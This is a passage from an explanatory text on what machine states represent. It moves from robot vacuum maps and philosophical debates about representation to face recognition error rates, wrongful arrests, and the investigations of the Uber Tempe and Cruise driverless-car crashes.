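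Neighbouring squares don't have to be stored close together in the memory chip. Likewise, as Artiga (2026) points out in *Understanding Structural Representations*, two neighbouring place cells in a rat's brain are no more likely to represent nearby places than two cells picked at random. But cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, and before a rat sets off, its place cells sometimes fire in the order in which it will pass through the places. Shea supposes that rats use these sequences to pick a short route. In most models of how they do this, activity starts at the cell for the place with the food and spreads outwards, much as the cleaner's numbers spread outwards from the bedroom.

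Honeybee dances are an example of an unexploited correspondence. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance, and different dances systematically stand for different directions. But according to Shea, a bee that follows one dance to the nectar doesn't compare it with other dances. So the match between the whole range of dances and the whole range of directions doesn't affect where that bee flies.

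Robert Cummins described a simple driverless car that exploits a correspondence between a card and a track. A pin sits in a slit in the card and steers the front wheels. As the car moves, cogs on the rear axle pull the card along, so the pin follows the slit. If the slit has the same bends as the track, the car gets round without touching the sides. Shea notes that the pin has to start in the right place, because nothing on board detects where the car is. If the car constantly detected its location and used that to set the pin's position along the card, it would no longer be exploiting the correspondence between distances on the card and distances on the track.

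The cleaner keeps checking its location by comparing its range readings with the distances between walls on the map. This check relies on distances on the map corresponding to distances in the home. The route planner also relies on this correspondence to work out the distance to rooms the robot isn't detecting.

The robot's program has access only to the map, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that the map alone explains what the robot does. To explain whether the robot succeeds, they argue, we also need to consider whether the map matches the home. Suppose the map shows the bedroom doorway on the left of the hall. The robot will turn left, and it will get through if the doorway is on the left and hit a wall if it is on the right. If we alter the map to show the doorway on the right, the results are reversed. We can therefore predict whether the robot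 will reach the bedroom from whether the map matches the home, but not from the map alone.

A closer match between the map and the home helps the robot only up to a point. A grid of 1-millimetre squares would need 2,500 times as many squares as a grid of 5-centimetre ones, and it would hardly make the robot better at finding the bedroom.

### Whether a bumper represents anything

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks scientists call far too many things representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he poses the "job description challenge", which is to show how a state serves as a representation in the system that contains it. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the challenge with the kidney. If a physiologist announced that kidneys use representations to filter blood, we would want to know what the word "representations" added to the explanation in terms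 of hormones and tubes.

Ramsey argues that detectors fail the challenge. They respond reliably to one thing and set off another, which makes them relays, or "causal mediators". He contrasts them with maps by describing two driverless cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. One is a version of Cummins's car, with a groove in the shape of the bend. The other has a rod that the side of the track pushes inwards, turning the steering wheel away from that side. Both cars get round, but only the groove stands in for the bend.

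The early cleaner is like the car with the rod. Its bumper closes a switch, the switch reverses the motors, and we can explain the whole sequence without mentioning representation. On Ramsey's view, the later cleaner's map is a representation but the switch is not. Dretske would object that the switch does represent obstacles, because it has the function of indicating them, just as the thermostat's strip has the function of indicating temperature. Ramsey could answer that the switch's function need not be to represent.

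A critic can also object that detectors have structural correspondences of their own. Suppose a cleaner's dirt sensor gives 1 volt for light dirt, 2 for moderate dirt and 3 for heavy dirt. The voltages are in the same order as the amounts of dirt. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would reply that the cleaner doesn't need this match. If we rewired the sensor to give 3 volts for light dirt and 1 for heavy dirt, the floor would be just as clean as long as each amount of dirt still triggered the right suction. But if we shuffled the squares of the map, leaving each with its old probability, the robot would drive into walls.

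They also see a difference in what controls the behaviour. Someone who has walked a route many times can turn left at the church and right at the second crossing just by responding to each landmark as it appears. A stranger who follows a satellite navigation system depends on what happens inside the system. The system can also plan next week's trip before there is anything for it to respond to.

Morgan doubts that structural representations are really distinct from detectors. He argues that anything that meets the conditions for being one also meets the conditions for being the other. He thinks they seem different only because people confuse structural representations with the mental models we use when we remember or imagine something. He also argues that plants contain structural representations. If he is right, having a map doesn't show that a robot vacuum cleaner has anything like a mind,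 though he allows that the map may be a genuine representation.

Artiga thinks the two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "structural representation". He distinguishes five definitions, each stricter than the one before. The weakest requires only that a system use states that are in the right places because of a correspondence, which even a simple on-off detector does. The second requires the system to use the relations between the states. The last three add, in turn, that some component responds to those relations, that the system performs varied mathematical operations on them, and that it can use them off-line, when the things they represent aren't driving them.

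The cleaner's map meets even the strictest of these requirements, since the planner works out routes through rooms that the laser can't reach. But Artiga suspects that in such cases we are so sure we're looking at a representation because of the off-line use rather than the correspondence. Correspondences occur in uninteresting cases as well as interesting ones, whereas reasoning about something absent is hard to explain without representations. He adds that a system can easily have some of the features on his list without the others. Animals' body clocks, for example, keep time for days without any light, yet they may only be detectors of the time of day.

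Many robot vacuums also have something like a body clock, a timer that starts them at ten every morning. The timer works without any input from the sun, but it can't guide the robot from the kitchen to the bedroom. So off-line use can't fully explain why the map is a better example of representation. The robot's plans for a room out of sight succeed because the map's squares are arranged like the floor, and Artiga accepts that off-line reasoning probably needs some such correspondence.

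### Brooks's case against maps

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued long before the Roomba that robots could do without internal models. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he recommended using the world as its own model. Robots of the time often spent minutes building a description of a room before they moved, and by then the room might have changed. Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one.

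One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand closed. The hand received no signal that the arm had found a can, so a person could put a can between Herbert's fingers and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

A cleaner with no map can't go on avoiding a wall that was never there, as in the mirror example. It also has no stored layout to go out of date. If someone moves the sofa, the cleaner bumps into it in its new place.

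The usual reply is that some tasks involve things that aren't present for a robot to respond to. Morgan notes that robots of this kind have done best at fairly simple sensing and movement skills, and that it isn't clear the approach extends to planning and reasoning. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call a task "representation-hungry" if it involves absent, non-existent or merely possible things. Cleaning only the bedroom is a modest example, because the robot can't sense anything from the kitchen floor that distinguishes the way to the bedroom from the way to the bathroom.

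Brooks's side can handle some of these cases by putting something in the world for the robot to respond to. Early Roombas came with a small device that shone an infrared beam across a doorway, and the robot turned back when it detected the beam. This created a keep-out zone without a map. But the owner had to buy a device for each doorway and move it to block a different one, while someone with a mapping cleaner only has to draw another rectangle on the map.

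Brooks's own laboratory also produced a robot that made maps, Maja Matarić's Toto. It followed walls and stored the landmarks it passed, such as a corridor or a wall on its left, as linked pieces of its control system. When someone sent Toto to a landmark, the piece for that landmark became active, and the activity spread along the links to the piece for Toto's current location. The links matched the order of the landmarks, and Toto used them to choose its way, so they seem to count as a map even though Toto had no central description of the building. Morgan makes the related point that arguments against representation in robotics often apply only to representations made of language-like symbols.

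Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, suggests a compromise in which being directed at things is a feature of a whole agent, while representing is a feature of mechanisms inside it. A simple creature could then be directed at the things around it without representing them, and would need representations only to be directed at things that don't exist. Schlicht is mainly concerned with organisms, and a further argument would be needed to show that a cleaner that bounces off walls is directed at them.

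### Mirrors, glass, chairs and a lifted robot

A mirror that stays on a wall causes a more lasting error than one that someone takes away. The robot maps a false room behind it, and every new scan adds hits that raise the probability the program assigns to that room. The laser cannot correct this error because none of its beams reach the space behind the wall. Clear glass causes the opposite error because much of the light goes through it. The program may mark the squares where a glass door stands as free and plan a route through them.

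The manufacturer Vorwerk warns customers that its robot may also mistake chairs standing next to each other for doors. Vorwerk says the robot divides a home into parcels of 4 by 4 metres and recognises rooms only if the doors meet certain criteria, such as being 90 centimetres wide. If a real door doesn't meet them, the robot treats it as a gap between obstacles and may make a parcel that extends into two rooms.

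The robot can also have an accurate map but the wrong position on it, for example if someone picks it up in the kitchen and puts it down in the bedroom. Its wheels haven't turned, so its position estimate is still in the kitchen. Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem.

To detect the mistake, the program calculates the readings the laser would give if the robot's estimated position were correct, and compares them with the actual readings. If they differ too much, the program tries other positions on the map. Here is a simplified example with four readings, in metres.

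| Position | Ahead | Right | Behind | Left | Total difference from the actual readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual readings | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | |
| Kitchen (current estimate) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Hall | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Bedroom | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The bedroom fits far better than the alternatives, so the program moves its estimate there and the robot can carry on. A real program uses hundreds of readings and tries thousands of positions and headings. Many animals do something similar when they return to a food source. According to Artiga, they store a snapshot of the view from that place and move to reduce the difference between the snapshot and what they see.

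The method can fail if two rooms have the same shape. The program may place the robot in the wrong bedroom, and the laser readings will fit the map until the robot leaves the room. A large mismatch doesn't show whether the estimated position or the map is wrong. If someone rearranged the kitchen while the robot was on its dock, the readings there won't fit the map, and the program should change the map. As with the robot that circled an object, the program has to determine how much weight to give the position estimate and the map.

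### Errors that the robot can find for itself

The philosopher Mark Bickhard thinks this ability to find errors matters a great deal. *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (Bickhard, 1993) starts from Morse code. Three dots can stand for the letter S because somebody who already understood "S" decided that they should. He thinks symbols in a computer have the same limitation. Their designer knows what they are supposed to stand for, but the system has no information about what they stand for, or even that they stand for anything. He says the same about activity in a frog's eye. Scientists can notice that it goes with certain patterns of light because they can observe both the activity and the light, which the frog cannot do.

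This applies to the occupancy grid. A programmer decided that 0.93 should mean "probably occupied", and an engineer can compare the grid with the home. The robot can't make the same comparison because it has no view of the home that is independent of the grid.

In later work Bickhard argued that a theory of representation must explain how a system can detect its own errors, as well as how it can make them. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) explain in *What does it mean to represent?* that, on this view, a state indicates snakes for the system that has it only to the extent that the system can find out when it has applied the state to something else. A person who takes a rope for a snake expects it to be able to move and bite, and can realise the mistake when it does neither. An animal can't use the history of natural selection to detect its errors, because that history is over and the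 animal has no access to it.

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, describes how a system could detect an error in its representation without comparing it directly with the world. An action that relies on a representation succeeds only if the world is a certain way. If the action fails, the representation was probably wrong, and the system itself can register the failure. He gives four conditions that together are enough for a mechanism to represent, though he doesn't claim that every representation must meet them all. The conditions are that the mechanism contains something that resembles its object in structure, that this guides action, that it can do so without causal contact with the object, and that the system can detect errors. He adds the last two because a key has to match its lock to open the door, but nobody thinks that a key represents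 a lock.

The cleaner meets the condition for some of its errors. If its map shows free floor where there is a glass door, the robot drives into the glass and its bumper switch closes. The program can then mark those squares as blocked and plan another route. Ramsey would call the bumper in the early cleaner a mere relay, but here it supplies evidence against the map. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect models and detectors to work together in this way, since a model that no detector could correct would become less and less accurate.

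Bickhard could object that the program only compares numbers, and that a programmer decided to count a large difference as an error. The simple robot in Shea's example also subtracted one number from another, but it used the difference to decide which way to drive and had no way to respond to a fault in its sensor. When the lifted cleaner's readings don't fit the program's estimate of where it is, the program discards that estimate and looks for a better one. The programmer chose the rule but didn't know that someone would carry the cleaner into the bedroom, and nobody has to tell the program that the cleaner has left the kitchen.

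It is harder to say that the cleaner is wrong when it takes the gap between chairs for a doorway. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya describe a neural network that has learned to classify faces as young or old by relying on wrinkles. If someone paints wrinkles on a young face, the network classifies it as old, but they argue that it has made no mistake from its own point of view, because it detected wrinkles that were there. Similarly, the cleaner detects a gap of the right width between two obstacles, and it drives through that gap without being blocked. We call the gap a false doorway because we know that doorways lead from one room to another, but the robot's later readings need not conflict with what it has stored.

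By Bickhard's standard, the robot can misrepresent a wall but perhaps not a doorway. Someone who ties content to function would disagree, since Vorwerk designed the robot to recognise rooms and it has failed to do so. A small change to the program would make the two sides agree. If the program predicted that doorways would stay in the same place from one clean to the next, the robot could detect its mistake once somebody pushed the chairs under the table.

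## Face recognition and mistaken identity

When face recognition software picks the wrong person out of a police database, it gets no signal like the one a robot vacuum cleaner gets when its bumper hits a glass door it had marked as open floor. The mistake may be discovered only when the person shows that he was somewhere else.

### From a photograph to a match

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the steps that such systems share. The software first finds a face in the image and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template or an embedding. A comparison program calculates a similarity score for two templates. If the score reaches the threshold that the system's owner has chosen, the system treats the two images as showing the same person.

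Suppose a template had only three numbers, though a real one typically has hundreds. One simple way to compare two templates is to multiply their first numbers, then their second, then their third, and add the results. A woman's phone stores the template (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the threshold is 0.7.

| Face in the new image | Template | Score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner, a year later | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | Match |
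| A stranger | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | No match |

With a threshold of 0.97 the phone would lock out its owner, and with a threshold of 0.4 it would let the stranger in.

Engineers train the network on photographs labelled with people's identities. Training adjusts the weights so that photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Nobody decides what each number in a template should stand for, and a number need not correspond to a simple feature such as the width of a nose.

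Scores from different algorithms are not comparable. Grother gives the results of comparing two pictures of John Lennon from about five years apart:

| Algorithm | Score | Pairs of different people that score as high | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | 48% | No match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% | No match |
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
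| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |

NEC's failed match has a higher score than Paravision's strong match. To interpret a score, we need to know how often the same algorithm produces one that high when it compares two different people.

### One comparison or ten million

A false match occurs when images of two different people score at or above the similarity threshold, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons in which this happens. A false non-match occurs when two images of the same person score below the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons in which this happens. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

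Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the face in front of the camera and the owner's stored template. Apple puts the false match rate of its Face ID system at about one in a million. A police search compares one image with every photograph in a database. If the false match rate is *f*, the database holds *N* photographs and the person in the image is in none of them, we should expect *Nf* false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

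1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With *f* at one in a million, this gives the following results.

| Photographs compared | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If about one comparison in a million produces a false match, a search of ten million photographs for someone who isn't in any of them will produce about ten false matches. If one of the photographs does show the person and the search finds it, about ten of the eleven matches will still be wrong. As with the smoke alarm, most of the signals can be false even when an error is unlikely on each occasion.

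Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against 500 photographs of known cheats. With 10,000 innocent visitors a day, the casino should expect five false matches a day.

The owner of a large database can raise the threshold to reduce false positives. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*, NIST compares search algorithms at a setting where three searches in a thousand produce a false positive. By the formula above, a search of ten million photographs would need a false match rate of about one in 3.3 billion to achieve that. Grother notes that the formula does not fit every algorithm, because some keep the rate of false positives roughly constant as the database grows.

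Police often use a different method, in which the software has no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, ranked by score, however low the scores are. If the suspect isn't in the database, all eight are wrong. Grother therefore gives the algorithm's false alarm rate in such searches as 100 per cent, and a human reviewer has to reject the candidates.

### How accurate the best systems are, and for whom

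In NIST's July 2024 results, one of NEC's algorithms missed the right person in only 0.15 per cent of searches (ID Tech, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). The leading systems have improved since. For the August 2026 results, the company Idemia reported first place in every mugshot search, including one with 12 million identities, and over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry (ID Tech, *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026).

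Grother says that a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the database contains the person, the stored photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. These conditions are hard to meet with a frame from a security camera. Grother also lists exceptions, including twins, attempts to deceive the system and differences between groups of people.

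NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It uses good frontal portraits and sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false match rate is 3 in 100,000 overall. Grother gives these figures for a 2023 algorithm by the company Innovatrics:

| Group | False match rate |
| --- | --- |
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
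| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The highest false match rate is over 200 times the lowest. NIST explains that such differences arise when an algorithm gives generally higher scores to pairs of faces from one group, which can happen if its training data contained too few faces from that group. Some algorithms developed in China have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. False non-matches depend more on the photography. For example, a badly lit picture of someone with dark skin may lack the detail the algorithm needs.

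The differences also appear in searches. Grother reports that one algorithm produced a false positive in one search in 500 for Eastern European women and, at the same threshold, in about one search in 16 for East Asian women.

The same score can be strong evidence that two photographs show the same person in one group of people and weak evidence in another. The correlational information it carries about identity depends on whose faces are being compared, so the average over everybody doesn't apply to a particular suspect.

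### What a template represents

The template on a phone might represent a particular individual, a face of a certain shape, or only the photograph the network computed it from.

The network's internal state correlates best with the photograph, its only input. But the smoke alarm's problem of distance applies here too, and the strongest correlation is a poor guide to what the state represents. Training rewards the network for ignoring details specific to one photograph, such as the lighting or a passing smile. The phone's owner doesn't care about the photograph either, and wants the phone to open only for her.

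Identical twins are an obvious way to test the other two answers. Apple warns that Face ID's false match rate is higher for twins and for siblings who look alike, and Grother puts identical twins at 0.7 per cent of the US population. If a woman's twin unlocks her phone, the match is correct, or nearly so, if the template represents a shape of face, but mistaken if it represents the owner.

Theories that appeal to functions favour the second answer, because a match between twins counts as an error in training if the labels give them separate identities, and because the owner bought the phone to keep other people out. A camera often receives information that distinguishes twins, which the phone misses when it confuses them. Grother thinks people may outdo the software on twins when the images are good enough, and that they can sometimes rule out a match by finding a small feature in only one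 of the pictures. This helps answer the objection that "this woman and not her twin" is too specific, like "uninfected frog food" for Millikan's frog. The frog cannot do better, because its eye receives no information about infection.

Unrelated look-alikes raise a further difficulty for the idea that templates represent shapes. No two photographs show exactly the same shape, so a template would have to represent "a face of *roughly* this shape", and the threshold would determine how roughly. The stored templates would then change their meaning whenever the system's owner moved the threshold. It is more natural to say that the templates still represent the same people and that the owner has changed how much evidence a match requires.

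The effects of age support the same conclusion. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men when the stored photograph showed them as young teenagers ten years earlier. Their faces had changed shape, so many of these non-matches would be correct if the templates represented shapes. We count them as misses because the people were the same.

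A harder case is the morph, a blend of two photographs that resembles both people. Grother describes how an accomplice can submit a morph with a passport application so that someone else can travel on the passport. The resulting template fits both faces about equally well, and both people's photographs went into it. The traveller's match is false because the passport office issued the document to the accomplice, much as the franchise holder in Panama decided which coins the checker was supposed to accept.

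A phone can unlock wrongly even when the template is accurate. If a thief holds up a printed photograph of the owner, the face in the picture is hers, so the template is accurate whether it represents her or the shape of her face. But the phone should unlock only if she is present, and many systems have a separate component to detect such attacks. The same picture would cause no problem in a police search, because everyone in the database is there as a photograph.

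Face recognition software can pick out the wrong face in a picture. NIST (2021) found that some of its mugshot test images contained tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, or photographs on the wall behind the person. Suppose a search identified the singer on a man's T-shirt. The template would represent the singer accurately but would be wrongly filed as the man's.

### Glasses that make a man match an actress

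In 2016 the computer scientist Mahmood Sharif and colleagues designed glasses to make face recognition fail. They calculated a coloured pattern using the internal workings of the network they were attacking, then printed it and fixed it to the frames. One network classified a man wearing a pair of these glasses as the actress Milla Jovovich.

Unlike a match between twins, this match is false whether the template represents an individual or a face shape, because the man's face was not shaped like Jovovich's. It would be correct only if the template represented something like "Jovovich, or anything else that produces these numbers". This is an instance of the disjunction problem in which someone deliberately looked for the extra causes.

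Newer sources still describe deception as a problem. Grother distinguishes impersonation, where the attacker tries to raise the similarity to someone else's template, from evasion, where he tries to lower the similarity to his own. NIST says that glasses and reflections can in principle cause false matches, but that these errors are algorithm-specific. They therefore depend on how a given network processes the image, whereas identical twins are a problem for any network because their faces really are alike.

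### Faces in electrical sockets

Face recognition software has to detect a face before it can recognise it, and it may detect one where there is none. People do this too when they see a face in an electrical socket. Baker and colleagues use such objects to show how a state that looks infallible can be mistaken.

They consider the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. They assume for the sake of argument that it responds to face-like objects in exactly the same way, though the study they draw on found differences. At their Level 1, where representing is just carrying information, the response represents "a face or a face-like thing", so it is correct when someone sees a socket that looks like a face. But if the response serves the task of identifying other humans, it fails at that task when a socket triggers it, and we can call it a misrepresentation of the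 socket as a face.

As with the coin checker, the same response can be right in one job and wrong in another. A camera that detected a face in a wall socket would be right if it worked for a photographer who collects pictures of objects that look like faces, but it would be making a mistake in a passport photo booth.

Baker and colleagues say that errors at Level 2 can also come from the format of the information. Activity patterns for faces and face-like objects might differ enough for a complex decoder to separate them, while a simple one gets some of them wrong. If the system can use only the simple decoder, those cases can count as misrepresentations.

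A phone might confuse twin sisters even if their templates differ in some small, consistent way, because the comparison program loses that difference when it reduces the templates to one score. Engineers can check what information the phone uses because they know this program is what reads the templates, whereas researchers studying a brain usually have to guess which decoder is available.

### Whether recognition has perceptual constancy

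A person looks about the same size at six metres as at three, although their image on the retina is half as tall. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge used it to distinguish perception from merely registering stimuli. On his view, a creature perceives something in its surroundings only if it can represent that thing, or one of its properties, as the same through large changes in the stimulation of its senses. A smoke alarm would not perceive smoke in this sense, because it does not distinguish what is happening in the room from what is happening in its chamber.

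When someone turns her head or walks into the shade, almost every pixel in her image changes, but a face recognition system's template of her should stay nearly the same. Baker and colleagues count this kind of invariance as one thing that can make a representation usable, because the parts of the system that use the representation don't have to allow for the angle of view.

Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search it with other photographs of himself. The searches ranked the portrait first, with a high score, for photographs that showed his face in shadow, tilted by 55 degrees or turned by 90 degrees. In the 2023 version, the most extreme photograph that was matched successfully showed the head turned by 60 degrees. There are still a few pictures that most algorithms fail to match.

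There is also evidence that the separation is incomplete. Grother reports that both false non-matches and false matches become more common as people turn their heads away from the camera. One would expect more false non-matches, since less of the face is visible, but the increase in false matches suggests that some of the similarity between two strangers in profile comes from their both being in profile. Low resolution has a similar effect, and an image 32 pixels wide can get a high score against a picture of somebody else. In these conditions the template partly reflects how the photograph was made, which seems to weaken the claim that it represents a face.

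Burge's requirement allows for some failures of constancy, which humans have too. Face recognition seems to meet the requirement within the range of poses and lighting that a good system can handle. This is a reason to think that the template represents something beyond the photograph, but it doesn't settle whether that is a face or the person whose face it is.

This would not mean that the phone perceives anything. Burge took perceiving to be something a whole individual does, and a template is a state of only one part of the phone. A template also discards the pose, whereas someone watching a friend turn away sees both that it is the same friend and that she has turned.

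### An arrest over a cheque in Kentucky

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. According to the lawsuit described in *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), a detective ran a still from the bank's security camera through face recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of another man. The lawsuit says the two men have very different head shapes and facial features. The detective concluded that the suspect was Osorio and, according to the lawsuit, did nothing further to confirm it.

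Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. The court has yet to decide whether the detective is liable.

The similarity score measured how close one template was to another. Nothing in the published account suggests that the software miscalculated it, and two different men can have similar templates. The list of candidates contained two men, but the security camera had filmed one suspect, so at least one candidate had to be wrong. The list was still not false if it was only meant to suggest people worth investigating. The detective, however, falsely believed that Osorio was the man at the bank. According to the lawsuit, the error was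 the detective's, because under the department's own policy face recognition could provide leads but could not establish anyone's identity.

The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. But the software only returned two men as possible matches, and it was the detective who concluded that one of them had passed a fake cheque.

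The answer would be different for a system that reported each result above a threshold as the same person. Such a report is correct only if the two images show the same person, so the report about Osorio would have been wrong. The system would have misrepresented him as the suspect without believing anything, and the detective's false belief would have been a second error that repeated the first.

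The threshold setting can determine whether a system issues such reports. Grother gives an example in which the two best candidates score 43.1 and 42.8. With a threshold of 45, the search returns nobody. If the investigator lowers the threshold to 42, the search returns both as leads, though no score has changed.

A second recent case shows how the error can spread from one person to another. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) concerns Dillon, a Fort Myers man whom police accused of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A magistrate approved the warrant, but the complaint alleges that the application left out the poor quality of the image used in the search, Dillon's denial, his distinctive features and a check of licence-plate readers that indicated his vehicles had not been in the county. If so, the magistrate's false belief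 came from the police, who chose what the magistrate saw. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

In a Reno case, an officer testified that the arrest should never have happened because nothing corroborated the face recognition match, according to the lawsuit quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

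### Whether a score is a claim

A judge in Ohio compared a face recognition match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough on its own to justify a search warrant. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* describes the ruling, which prosecutors appealed. The comparison makes legal sense, but an informant who names someone is making a claim that he either believes or is lying about, and he could have said nothing if he didn't know. Software that always returns eight candidates does so even when none of them is the right person. ACLU of Ohio notes that police in the Ohio case testified that the search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people", so the result was closer to a list of possible suspects than to a tip naming one person.

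A score is closer to a reading on an instrument. A fault in the program can make it wrong about how similar two templates are, but it is neither true nor false as an answer to "Is this the man?" Someone could turn it into a claim by calculating the probability that the two photographs show the same person, but the calculation would need to include the size of the database, the group the person belongs to and the chance that the suspect is in the database at all. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes a former Detroit police chief's estimate that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. If the search is large enough, an error rate like that is possible even when the scores are very high.

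The people who design and buy these systems share the blame with the officers, because they decide how many candidates appear, whether the scores are visible and whether the screen labels the first candidate a "match". They also rely on human review, although Grother stresses that people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when tired, hurried or untrained.

Checking a candidate by eye also adds little evidence, because the search has already picked out the people in ten million photographs who look most like the suspect. The officer should expect a resemblance even if the suspect isn't in the database. Counting that resemblance as new evidence would be like the robot vacuum cleaner counting three reflections from the same mirror as three separate pieces of evidence for a wall. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as a licence-plate reader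 or a record of where the person was.

The difference between the score and the belief is also clearest here. A detective who learned that Osorio had been elsewhere on the day of the fraud should have stopped believing that he was the man at the bank, even though the similarity between the two photographs would not have changed.

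## Two driverless-car accidents and what the cars registered

The software in a driverless car acts on its own internal states within a fraction of a second, whereas a face recognition score has no effect until somebody acts on it. The software also records many of these states. After two serious accidents, investigators used these records to work out what each car had registered about a pedestrian and how that affected its driving.

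### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

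The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class and from the object's tracking history, the places where the system had already detected it. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

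Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history, and it could not work out speed or direction from a single position. Suppose someone walks straight across a road at 1.4 metres a second. From two positions half a second apart, the software can predict that in five seconds she will be 7 metres further across. If it discards the first position, the remaining one is consistent with her walking either way or standing still.

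| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
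| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The system kept detecting the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no history. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the goal associated with it led the system to predict that she would move along the road instead of across it.

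Even if the system had correctly classed the person as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted the crossing. The designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to pedestrians, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely saw people do this. The system could have predicted such a crossing from a person's movements, but only while it continued to class that person as a pedestrian.

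At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency, which its designers had defined as a situation that called for braking beyond certain limits. The system was designed to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over, and it gave the operator no warning during that second. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It didn't brake hard because the designers had ruled out maximum braking when this could only make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

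What the software registered can be only part of the explanation for the pedestrian's death. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, which drugs may have influenced. Uber had arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and the car avoided hitting her in 17 of them.

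### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car. Cruise (2024), which operated the driverless car, published a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

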